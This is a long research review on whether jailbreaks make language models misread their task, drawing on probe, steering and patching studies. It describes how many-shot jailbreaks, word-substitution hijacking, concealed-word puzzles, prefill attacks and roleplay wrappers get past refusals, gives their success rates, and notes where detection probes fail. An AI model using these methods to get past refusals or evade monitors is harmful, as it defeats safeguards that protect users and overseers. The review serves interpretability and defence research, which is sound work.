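# Can a language model be misled about what task it is doing, and can its internal states reveal it?

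## How a model represents the task it has been given

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The right continuation usually depends partly on facts the text doesn't state, so the model has to infer what the request is, who is making it, and whether the setting is real use or a test. Safety training relies on these inferences, because the same question may warrant helping one person and refusing another. It therefore matters whether an input can cause a wrong inference, whether harmful behaviour follows, and whether the error is detectable in the numbers the model computes before it answers.

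A model's task identification is its internal interpretation of what it is being asked to do, for whom and in what setting. For example, the prompt "a →" could call for the next letter of the alphabet, "b", or for the capital, "A". A capable model answers "b" if "c → d, m → n" comes before the prompt, and "A" if "c → C, m → M" does. The final request is the same in both cases, but the model identifies a different task. This interpretation is a pattern in the model's internal states rather than something held in a separate part of the model, and researchers have a small set of tools for finding such patterns and interfering with them.

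### Internal states and the tools for reading them

Language models process text in a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token (4,096 in this model), called the internal state or activation. Each layer updates the lists from the layer below, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer's list for the final token determines what comes next. Just as two numbers give a point on a plane, the 4,096 numbers give a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and most of the tools for studying activations use plain geometry in that space.

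A direction is a line in the space along which one property varies. The usual way to find one is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property, average the states for each set, and subtract:

$$w = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the two averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives $w$ a length of one. The dot product $h \cdot w$ measures how far a new state $h$ lies along the line. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) built a direction for harmful intent this way from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

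A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from internal states. The common linear kind turns the score into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ from labelled examples, and the weights need not match the difference of means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a trained probe uses every example rather than the two class averages, and can separate the classes better when the averages represent them poorly.

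Directions and probes can be used to read a model's states without changing them, while steering and patching change the states during a run. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the state, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and checks whether the output changes. Patching replaces the state with one saved from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites a chosen state with the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, any movement comes from states that carry information about the landmark, and not from what the prompts share, such as being in English.

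A two-dimensional example illustrates these methods. Suppose that two capital-letter prompts produce the states (0, 1) and (2, 1), and two next-letter prompts produce (3, 5) and (5, 5). The averages are (1, 1) and (4, 5). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is $w$ = (0.6, 0.8). The averages score 1.4 and 6.4 along it. If we use $w$ as the probe's weights and set $b$ = −3.9, a state halfway between the averages gets a probability of one half. A new prompt that produces the state (2, 4) scores 4.4, and the probe gives a probability of $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, that the task is "next letter". Steering by −2 along $w$ moves the state to (0.8, 2.4) and lowers the probability to 0.18. Patching in the state (2, 1) from a capital-letter run instead lowers it to 0.13. These figures don't measure the model's behaviour, so the experimenter still has to let the altered run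 finish and see whether the model prints "b" or "A".

### How far to trust a reading

The standard score for a detector is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless input; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toy probe above scores 1 because it ranks both next-letter states above both capital-letter ones. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks when false alarms must be rare, as they must for a monitor that screens millions of mostly harmless requests. All the directions that Llorente-Saguer fitted to labelled examples had an average AUROC above 0.96. When only 1% of harmless prompts were allowed to raise an alarm, the best method caught 80% of the harmful ones and the plain difference of means caught 71%. One dedicated safety classifier, with an AUROC of 0.94, caught 30%.

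Probes can also score well by using a shortcut, a feature such as length or format that lets them succeed without reading the intended property. In the data Llorente-Saguer used, all the harmful prompts ended in a full stop and most of the harmless ones did not, so a classifier could have separated them almost perfectly by punctuation alone. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation first. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a subtler case, in which probes picked up the format of the task rather than the model's mode of reasoning. The same paper also demonstrates a control for steering, in which the model's state is pushed equally hard in a random direction. If that changes the output just as much, the effect is not specific to the chosen direction.

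Even steering that passes this control may produce the right behaviour without recreating a state the model reaches by itself. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a case in which 800 mutually perpendicular directions all steered a model towards writing code. They can hardly all be the state the model uses when someone asks for code. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines this distinction.

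Failing to read something from a model's internal states is also weak evidence that it is absent. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models on 12 simple tasks and also tried to read the correct answers at every layer by passing intermediate states through each model's own output stage. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though this method could not recover the answer at any layer. A more flexible probe recovered the answer in five of those ten, but no decoder Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

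### The task-vector experiment

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, that a single internal state can represent a task, though the models they tested are now several generations old. They gave models such as LLaMA and GPT-J a few examples of a task followed by an arrow, much like the letter prompts above, across 18 tasks with one-token answers. They saved the state at the final arrow, partway up the layers, as the "task vector", using a dummy query so that the state could not contain the answer. They then ran the model on a query with no examples and patched the vector in at the arrow. The models kept roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples, compared with 10 to 20% without the patch.

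In a further run, the examples in the prompt showed task A, but the patched-in vector came from task B.

| Examples in the prompt (task A) | Vector patched in (task B) | Accuracy on A, no patch | Accuracy on B, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

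The models mostly did the task the vector specified, even when the prompt contained examples of a different one. For simple tasks, then, a model's internal representation of the task can override the examples that would normally produce it.

Later work has found tasks that a single vector cannot represent. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a patched vector acts like a single blended example, and they predicted mathematically that it would fail on most two-way mappings. When asked to switch the case of letters in either direction, Llama-7B scored 1.00 with ten examples in the prompt and 0.55 with the vector, which is about chance. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested both task vectors and function vectors, which are similar, but which experimenters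 build from a few attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) and add to the state instead of swapping in. The vectors worked well for identifying the negating word in a sentence, but accuracy ranged from 0 to 50% for marking which part of the sentence that word negates.

How a model represents a task also depends on how the prompt presents it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors for the same tasks from examples and, separately, from written instructions. The 20 most important attention heads for examples and the 20 for instructions had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Davidson and colleagues expect this to make monitoring harder, particularly when someone has disguised the task, because a readout built on one type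 of prompt may miss the same task presented in another way.

The most important qualification for detection is that a probe may correctly identify the task from a state that does not cause the model to perform it. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained decoders on the states at punctuation and formatting tokens throughout a prompt. At nearly all of these tokens, the decoders could tell which of 14 tasks was under way. But when the researchers patched the same states into a bare prompt, almost none of them made the model perform the task. The state that did formed mainly at the colon just before the answer, and when a prompt chained several different tasks together, it covered only the first.

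There is also evidence that the reading comes in degrees. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models on sequences such as the rolls of biased dice, where the "task" is to work out which die is rolling. The internal state came close to a weighted average of the task vectors:

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

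Here $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\theta_k$ the vector for task $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ a part that depends only on the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to one and approximate the probability of each task given the text so far. This description failed on a bracket-matching language whose history has no short summary. Tasks outside the training set used a set of directions nearly perpendicular to those of the training tasks. Where the description holds, an input can shift some of the weight from one task to another without replacing the first task entirely. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives similar evidence for language models, where a function vector is close to a sum of contributions from the individual examples, with more weight on those that make clear which task it is. A short part of a prompt that clearly indicates a task could therefore outweigh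 a lot of other text.

### What counts as spoofing

Hendel and colleagues inserted the wrong task into the model directly, but an attacker can normally supply only text. Spoofing means an input or setup that gives the model a false internal reading of its task, so that its behaviour follows that reading. Identifying a case of spoofing requires checking whether the input changed the internal reading, whether the new reading was false, and whether it caused the behaviour.

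To show a shift, researchers compare the states for matched inputs, ideally the same request with and without its framing (the persona, scenario, format or stated purpose around it), and rule out shortcuts such as length. Probes can now make distinctions as fine as which coding instruction a model is following or which speaker it attributes a passage to. But the results depend on which token positions the probe reads. Llorente-Saguer found that a harm direction taken from the words of a request and one taken from the last token before the answer were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer of the same models.

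Whether a model represents its task correctly depends on a fact outside the model. If a user puts a dangerous request in a short story, an internal state that represents the text as fiction is correct, unless it also represents the request as harmless.

Showing that a false reading of the task caused the behaviour requires an intervention. If it did, restoring the true reading by steering or patching should bring the refusal back, and inserting the false reading while the model processes a plain request should remove the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different experiments, because restoring a behaviour shows that a state is sufficient for it, while breaking a behaviour shows that the state is necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, if either of two components can produce a behaviour, disabling one changes nothing even though both matter.

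Philosophers who ask when an internal state represents something give similar criteria. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that the state carry information about a property, that the system use this information in its task, and that the state be capable of misrepresenting the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also requires that the behaviour be robust to small changes in the surroundings. This requirement is sensible here too, since an effect that vanishes under a light paraphrase is weak evidence that the model misread its task.

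A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A successful jailbreak doesn't by itself answer any of the three questions, because it shows only the model's output. The model may have complied because it formed the false reading of its task. Harm recognition is the model's internal distinction between a harmful request and a matched harmless one. It may equally have stayed intact while the prompt weakened the refusal signal, the state near the start of the answer that leads the model to decline.

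Publicly available "abliterated" models demonstrate that second possibility. They are ordinary chat models from which someone has removed the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer compared them with the originals in four model families and found that the harm direction separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well in both, with AUROC differing by no more than 0.003. The models were small, with about a billion parameters or fewer, and the prompts were plain requests rather than jailbreaks. Still, someone who saw only the answers could not tell such a model from one that did not represent the requests as harmful.

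The same ambiguity arises in prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. The model may have represented the hidden text as coming from the user, or it may have represented the source correctly and followed the instructions anyway.

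## Prompts that make a model misread the task or a key word

An attacker who can only supply text can still invent evidence about the task. Researchers have looked inside models during attacks that pad the prompt with invented conversations, give an ordinary word a dangerous meaning, or hide the dangerous word in a puzzle. In all three, part of the model's interpretation of the request is wrong or forms late. The evidence that this causes the harmful answer is much stronger for the puzzle attack than for the other two.

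### Many-shot jailbreaking

In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks a new harmful question. With enough exchanges, the model continues the pattern and answers a question it would normally refuse, according to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), which credits the discovery to Anil and colleagues. The attack requires a model that accepts very long prompts.

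One explanation is that the exchanges act as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, suppose that a safety-trained model has two hidden modes, a safe one ($s$) and a harmful one ($h$) that is more likely to produce harmful answers. Safety training makes the harmful mode unlikely at the outset, with a probability $\lambda$ that is small but not zero. Each example then shifts the odds:

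$$\log O_k = \log O_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad e_i = \log \frac{P(d_i \mid \text{earlier examples}, h)}{P(d_i \mid \text{earlier examples}, s)}$$

Here $O_0 = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$ is the odds of the harmful mode before any examples, $O_k$ is the odds after $k$ examples, and $d_i$ is the $i$-th example. The left side is the log-odds of the harmful mode. The first term on the right is the starting point, which safety training sets. Each term in the sum is positive if the example is more likely in the harmful mode than in the safe one, and negative if less likely. The function $\sigma$ from the probe formula turns the total into a probability.

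Suppose, using invented numbers, that every harmful exchange is twice as likely in the harmful mode as outside it. Each exchange then adds log 2 to the total, which doubles the odds of the harmful mode. If the odds start at 1 to 999, they reach 1,024 to 999 after ten exchanges.

| Harmful examples | Probability of harmful mode, starting at 1 in 1,000 | Probability of harmful mode, starting at 1 in 1,000,000 |
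|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |

The probability barely moves at first, then climbs steeply and levels off. If the model complies 90% of the time in the harmful mode and 2% in the safe one, it complies about 47% of the time after ten examples in the middle column. The right-hand column starts a thousand times safer, but an attacker needs only ten more examples to reach the same rate.

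In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian curve to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuning lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought it back.

The attack also works on newer commercial models. When Zhang and colleagues used text examples, their success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 11% with no examples to 47% with twelve, and against Gemini 3.5 from 19% to 51%. With eight examples, the rate for GPT-5.4 was 12% when a quarter were harmful and 36% when all were.

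None of this shows that a model computes anything like Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian curve with three non-Bayesian ones on seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.163, and the other three had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. They conclude only that real behaviour is compatible with the Bayesian account.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the two modes in the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text. They collected states from its responses and found that two clusters described the states better than one, three or four. But if some responses were refusals and others were not, their states might well form two clusters whether or not the model had inferred a hidden mode from the examples.

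*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) comes closer to testing cause and effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, behaviour followed an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew, and steering the model's activations shifted the curve, much as a change in the starting odds would. Steering can therefore have some of the same effects as examples, but this doesn't show that examples act through the same internal states.

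### What the examples teach

The formula leaves the "harmful mode" undefined, and it could be a general habit of complying. If so, exchanges where the assistant answers an ordinary question should strengthen it too. Dai and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by mixing harmless and harmful exchanges in the same prompt. Each prompt ended with one of 1,404 harmful requests, none of which came from the pools that supplied the examples. They ran every request twice, with different random examples, and used a classifier to detect refusals.

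They first fixed the total number of exchanges, at between 4 and 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. The share made a clear difference at every total in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, which it would not have done if the examples taught the model only to comply. GPT-OSS-20B resisted the attack much better, but the share still mattered once the prompt held 32 exchanges or more.

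They then fixed the number of harmful exchanges, $N_h$, at 8, 16 or 32, and varied the number of harmless ones, $N_b$. To the results they fitted

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model complies with the final request. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures what the harmless exchanges do. The last column below applies the fitted formula to a prompt that goes from no harmless exchanges to 31.

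| Model | $\beta_2$ | Change in the odds of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | −50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | −46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, finished model | −0.012 | −4% (not statistically significant) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +12% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, after supervised fine-tuning only | +0.092 | +38% |

In Gemma and Llama, ordinary helpful exchanges roughly halved the odds of a harmful answer. Distance can't explain the drop, because the helpful exchanges came before the harmful ones in these prompts and so didn't move them further from the final request. Dai and Patel suggest that the helpful exchanges reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. This is a guess based on the models' behaviour, since they did not examine internal states.

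The two OLMo rows are the most informative because they come from one model at different stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, harmless example exchanges made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, as we would expect if it learned from them to comply in general. The effect disappeared after the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The finished model seems to learn something narrower from the examples, closer to "answer harmful requests".

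This fits the log-odds formula fairly well. An assistant answers harmless questions in either mode, so a harmless exchange should be about equally likely under both and contribute a term near zero, as it does in the finished OLMo. Zhang and colleagues assume that harmless examples always count against the harmful mode. Their assumption matches the results for Gemma and Llama but not for GPT-OSS or the half-trained OLMo. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned.

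A plain sum of equal terms also can't account for the effect of order. With 32 exchanges of each kind, Dai and Patel found that the harmful ones increased compliance most when they came last. Moving them to the front cut compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Zhang and colleagues instead spread the same examples over several turns of a conversation. Success still rose with the number of examples, and they conclude that placement doesn't matter, though eight harmful text examples succeeded 47% of the time across turns and 53% in a single prompt. The general formula can allow for order, because each term depends on what came before, but then it no longer predicts a simple curve.

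Dai and Patel also started every example answer with the same neutral label, to see whether models would copy it. Llama-3.1-8B used the label in 87% of its refusals. It copied the format of the example answers but not their compliance, so a probe that detected whether the model was following the examples would not reveal whether it was about to refuse. Gemma almost never copied the format when it refused.

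### Examples as temporary training

A rival account compares the examples to fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that harmful exchanges in a prompt have nearly the same effect as a short round of training on them, although the stored weights stay the same. If so, the internal state $Z$ for a request $x$ should move by roughly

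$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\, \nabla_\theta L_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\eta$ is the size of the training step, and $L_i$ is the model's error in predicting the $i$-th harmful answer. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the rate of change with respect to the weights. Each term in the sum is the shift in the state for $x$ that a small training step on one example would produce.

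They also measured the shift using a two-dimensional map made from the states of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. They plotted the final-token state of a fixed harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful exchanges. After one exchange, the states were among those of the harmful prompts. After 16, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side, and the states for 2, 4 and 8 exchanges fell in order between the two. This happened in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

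The measurement is more convincing than the derivation. The derivation assumes that the prompt acts like a training step, then calculates how such a step would change the state. It also averages over the examples. If the examples are alike, the average stays the same however many there are, so the formula explains a growing drift only if the step size $\eta$ also grows. By contrast, *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* treats learning from a prompt and fine-tuning as distinct algorithms whose internal representations can be compared.

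The drift fits both accounts. If internal states are weighted averages of task vectors, as Yan and colleagues found in small models, then a gradual shift of weight from one task to another would also look like a steady drift. Chen and colleagues propose a defence that adds one example of a refused request to the end of the prompt, which substantially reduces the attack's success. This result also fits both accounts, because the added example could work as a corrective training step or as evidence for the safe mode.

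Either way, the drift is the best sign that a many-shot prompt changes how the model reads the request itself. The request is still harmful, but the model's internal state for it moves to the harmless side, which is a misreading. The model may also be wrong about the assistant, since the attacker wrote the earlier answers attributed to it. A stricter comparison would place the same request after the same number of harmless exchanges, because a long prompt may shift the state regardless of its content.

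It is less clear whether the shift causes the compliance. One could test this by saving the state from a run with the request alone, patching it into the many-shot run, and checking whether the model refuses again. A probe that reads only the final token could miss the attack once the state has crossed to the harmless side. But the harmful exchanges are visible earlier in the prompt, so a monitor that reads the whole text could detect the attack much more easily.

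### An ordinary word with a dangerous meaning

Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, studied an attack that leaves no dangerous word in the prompt. The surrounding text uses an ordinary word in place of a dangerous one, and the final request does the same. The substitution also works with harmless words. In one demonstration, a prompt used "zebra" wherever "cake" belonged, and ChatGPT gave a cake recipe when asked about making a zebra.

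The tests used simplified versions of the requests in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with each reduced to a single harmful concept. Another model scored the answers on how specific and convincing they were, with refusals scoring zero, and the success rates come from those scores.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 31% |
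| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% |
| o1 | 15% |

The attack also got past LLaMA-Guard-3-8B, Meta's model for screening out unsafe content, 92% of the time. All of these systems are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, and the internal measurements are of more lasting interest.

Yona and colleagues used two tools to follow the meaning of the substituted word through the layers. The first is the logit lens. A model normally chooses its next word by multiplying the last layer's state by a matrix, $W_U$, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the state $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

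$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The top-scoring token is only a rough guess at what the state represents at that point, because training does not require the earlier layers to be readable this way.

On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they applied the lens to a single request with and without the misleading context. The lens gave the dangerous word only when the context was present, from about layer 55 of 80 onwards at the position of the substituted word and from about layer 40 at the position just before it. The result at the preceding position is weaker evidence about meaning, because late-layer states largely encode a prediction of the next token, and the context had made the dangerous word a good prediction.

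The lens produced mostly meaningless fragments on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so Yona and colleagues used a second tool for their main measurement. Nadaf found that the lens had the same limitation with simple tasks.

That tool, Patchscopes, uses the model to interpret its own states. The experimenter writes a separate, harmless prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; ? →", then takes the studied word's state at some layer and patches it in at the question mark, before the first layer. The model processes the patched state as if it were a word and continues the pattern. If the state represents "cake", the model should write "cake", even if the original token was "zebra". To correct for the tool's own biases, Yona and colleagues subtracted the probabilities that the same prompt gave without a patch.

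The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and 29 harmful requests with ten context sentences each. The model mostly repeated the ordinary word in the early layers and the dangerous word in the middle to late layers. The ordinary meaning still dominated at layer 12, where earlier research had found that a single direction controls refusal most effectively.

This suggests that the attack works because the model determines whether to refuse before the dangerous meaning has formed. Yona and colleagues compare it to a software bug in which a program checks a value but uses it only after it has changed. But they chose the 29 requests because the attack had worked on them. If the dangerous meaning forms just as late in requests that the model refuses, then timing can't explain why it answers some requests and refuses others.

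Alternatively, they suggest that the state mixes both meanings, with enough of the dangerous one to shape the answer but too little to trigger a refusal. The results by model size give this some support. The smallest Gemma-3 models took the word literally and gave harmless answers. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, gave harmful answers after a single context sentence but refused more often as more were added. More context may push the dangerous meaning past the threshold for refusal, or it may just give the model more dangerous-sounding sentences to react to.

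This case does not fit neatly into the tests for spoofing. The context changes the word's internal state, and two decoders agree on how, but the late-layer reading is correct because the word does stand for something dangerous in this prompt. The model also answered the question the attacker meant to ask. If either reading is false, it is the early-layer one, in which the word still has its ordinary meaning. The attack counts as spoofing only if the refusal depends on that early reading, and the evidence for this is that the layers coincide. Patching the word's late state into a layer below 12 and checking whether the model then refuses would test this.

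The results suggest that a probe on the later layers might detect the dangerous meaning, though Yona and colleagues did not evaluate any defences. A word filter would miss it, and a probe on the early layers would probably detect only an ordinary word.

### A word the model wrote before it recognised the request

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced an attack on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and ran the kind of intervention missing from the other two cases. The prompt contained the name of a weapon hidden in an innocent-looking phrase, with instructions to work out the word and explain how to make the weapon. Haiku wrote the word, began to explain, then refused in its second sentence. The researchers wanted to know why it didn't refuse at once.

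Their method breaks internal states down into features, patterns that tend to be active when a recognisable concept is present. They draw a graph of which features contributed to each word of the output. When someone asks Haiku directly how to make the weapon, the graph is simple. Features for the weapon combine with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. These activate features for harmful requests, which lead to the first word of a refusal.

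In the graph for the concealed version, separate groups of features each contributed some of the word's letters. Until Haiku had written the word, it had no internal representation of the weapon that could have triggered a refusal. It even had about a 10% chance of getting the last letters wrong.

That explains the first word but not the rest of the sentence. Once Haiku had written the weapon's name, features for the weapon became active, but features for harmful requests stayed weak. The two best candidates for the latter reached about 30% and 10% of their levels in the direct request. The researchers suspected that Haiku now represented both a weapon and a request for instructions but had not connected the two. The request was in the user's message, and the weapon's name was in Haiku's own answer.

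To test this, they artificially activated a feature for making the weapon at the point where Haiku had just written its name. The features for harmful requests became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general weapon features had much less effect, raising the chance of a refusal to 6% at most. This supports the idea that Haiku had the concept of a weapon but had not understood the request as a whole. However, they had to set the feature to ten times the strength it naturally reaches later in the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that activation at normal strength would cause a refusal.

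Haiku connected the two by itself a few words later, when it restated the request at the start of its answer. The features for making the weapon then rose to about 80% of their level in the direct request, but the chance that the model would start to refuse at that point was only about 5%. As the sentence went on, it became harder to switch to a refusal while staying grammatical and consistent, and the model continued until the full stop. Features that mark the start of a new sentence then helped trigger the refusal. When the researchers changed the prompt to discourage sentence breaks, the model gave a fuller answer.

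The delay therefore had two causes. At first, the model was solving a word puzzle and answering a how-to question without representing these as a request for a weapon. Of the three attacks, this one shows the clearest misreading, and it is the only one where inserting the correct reading restored the refusal. Later, the model read the task roughly correctly but continued the harmful answer because it was already partway through a sentence. Suppressing the new-sentence features had opposite effects depending on whether the researchers also let the model's attention change, so part of the mechanism lies in attention and remains unexplained, because their graphs don't capture it.

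*HARC* (2026) found a similar delay in PAIR, an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. While the target model read the prompt, its internal state lay on the harmless side of the harm direction. Signals for both harm and refusal returned strongly while it was answering, but too late to change the course of the answer. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) notes that models sometimes add a disclaimer after a harmful answer. It argues that models are aware of the harm throughout, but that the pull towards fluent, consistent text suppresses this awareness. It proposes probing for the awareness while the model writes.

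A model can also recognize a prompt as harmful and still comply if an attacker supplies the opening words of its answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested such attacks. The models complied even though a probe still scored the prompts as harmful, at 0.91 to 0.98, and the probe caught every such case with no false alarms. In a test on 100 prompts, strengthening the harm direction during the answer raised the refusal rate by 34 percentage points more than an equally strong random push, so a model can still refuse after it has begun to answer if the signal is strong enough. A monitor can detect these attacks with a probe on the prompt alone, whereas it can't detect an attack that uses a concealed word until the model starts to write.

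## Roleplay prompts that weaken refusal without hiding the harm

A roleplay jailbreak states the harmful request openly and surrounds it with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer, whereas most of the attacks described so far disguise the request or precede it with invented evidence. To find out whether a model that complies has failed to recognize the harm, researchers need to measure harm recognition and the refusal signal separately. At first they treated the two as one thing.

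### Separating harm recognition from refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in many open chat models. As *HARC* recounts, they built it from the difference between a model's states on harmful and harmless requests, at a token after the user's words. When they removed this direction from a model's states, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added the direction, it refused harmless ones. Comparing harmful with harmless requests can't show whether the direction also represents the model's judgement of harm, because a model normally refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones.

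In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They read the model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the states for harmful requests that the model answered were close to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were close to those for harmless requests that it answered. The wrongly refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. The earlier state therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one what the model is about to do.

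Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another way to show that the directions differ. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Models normally answer "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

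In the reverse case, where the request was for a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No", according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. The direction seems to promote words of refusal even when they mean that the request is safe. When a reader raised this problem, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may elicit refusal words rather than represent a decision to decline. The experiment is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, but weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents.

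### The roleplay experiment

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, applied this distinction to roleplay. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, a similar collection, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each by hand, keeping the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They put both versions into four "wrappers", which presented the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (a simulated attack for testing defences) or a historical case study.

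Four open models from 2024 and 2025 received the requests with and without the wrappers. Depending on the model and benchmark, they refused 41.0 to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, but only 0 to 10.4% of the wrapped ones, averaged over the four wrappers.

To see what had changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues measured the harm contrast, which is the average state for harmful requests minus the average for their harmless counterparts. They measured it over the words of the request and again over the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn, just before the answer. At each place, they compared the contrast with the wrapper, $\delta$, to the contrast without it, $r$:

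$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without the wrapper, and 0 means nothing is left along that direction. Suppose $r$ is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the wrapper shortens the contrast to (1.8, 2.4) without turning it, the score is 15/25, or 0.6. If the wrapper turns it to (5, 0) without shortening it, the score is also 0.6.

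The next table gives the AdvBench scores, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. It covers only requests that the model refused without a wrapper, split by whether the model still refused them with one.

| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Answer start, refusal lost | Answer start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
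| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | no cases | 0.07 | no cases |

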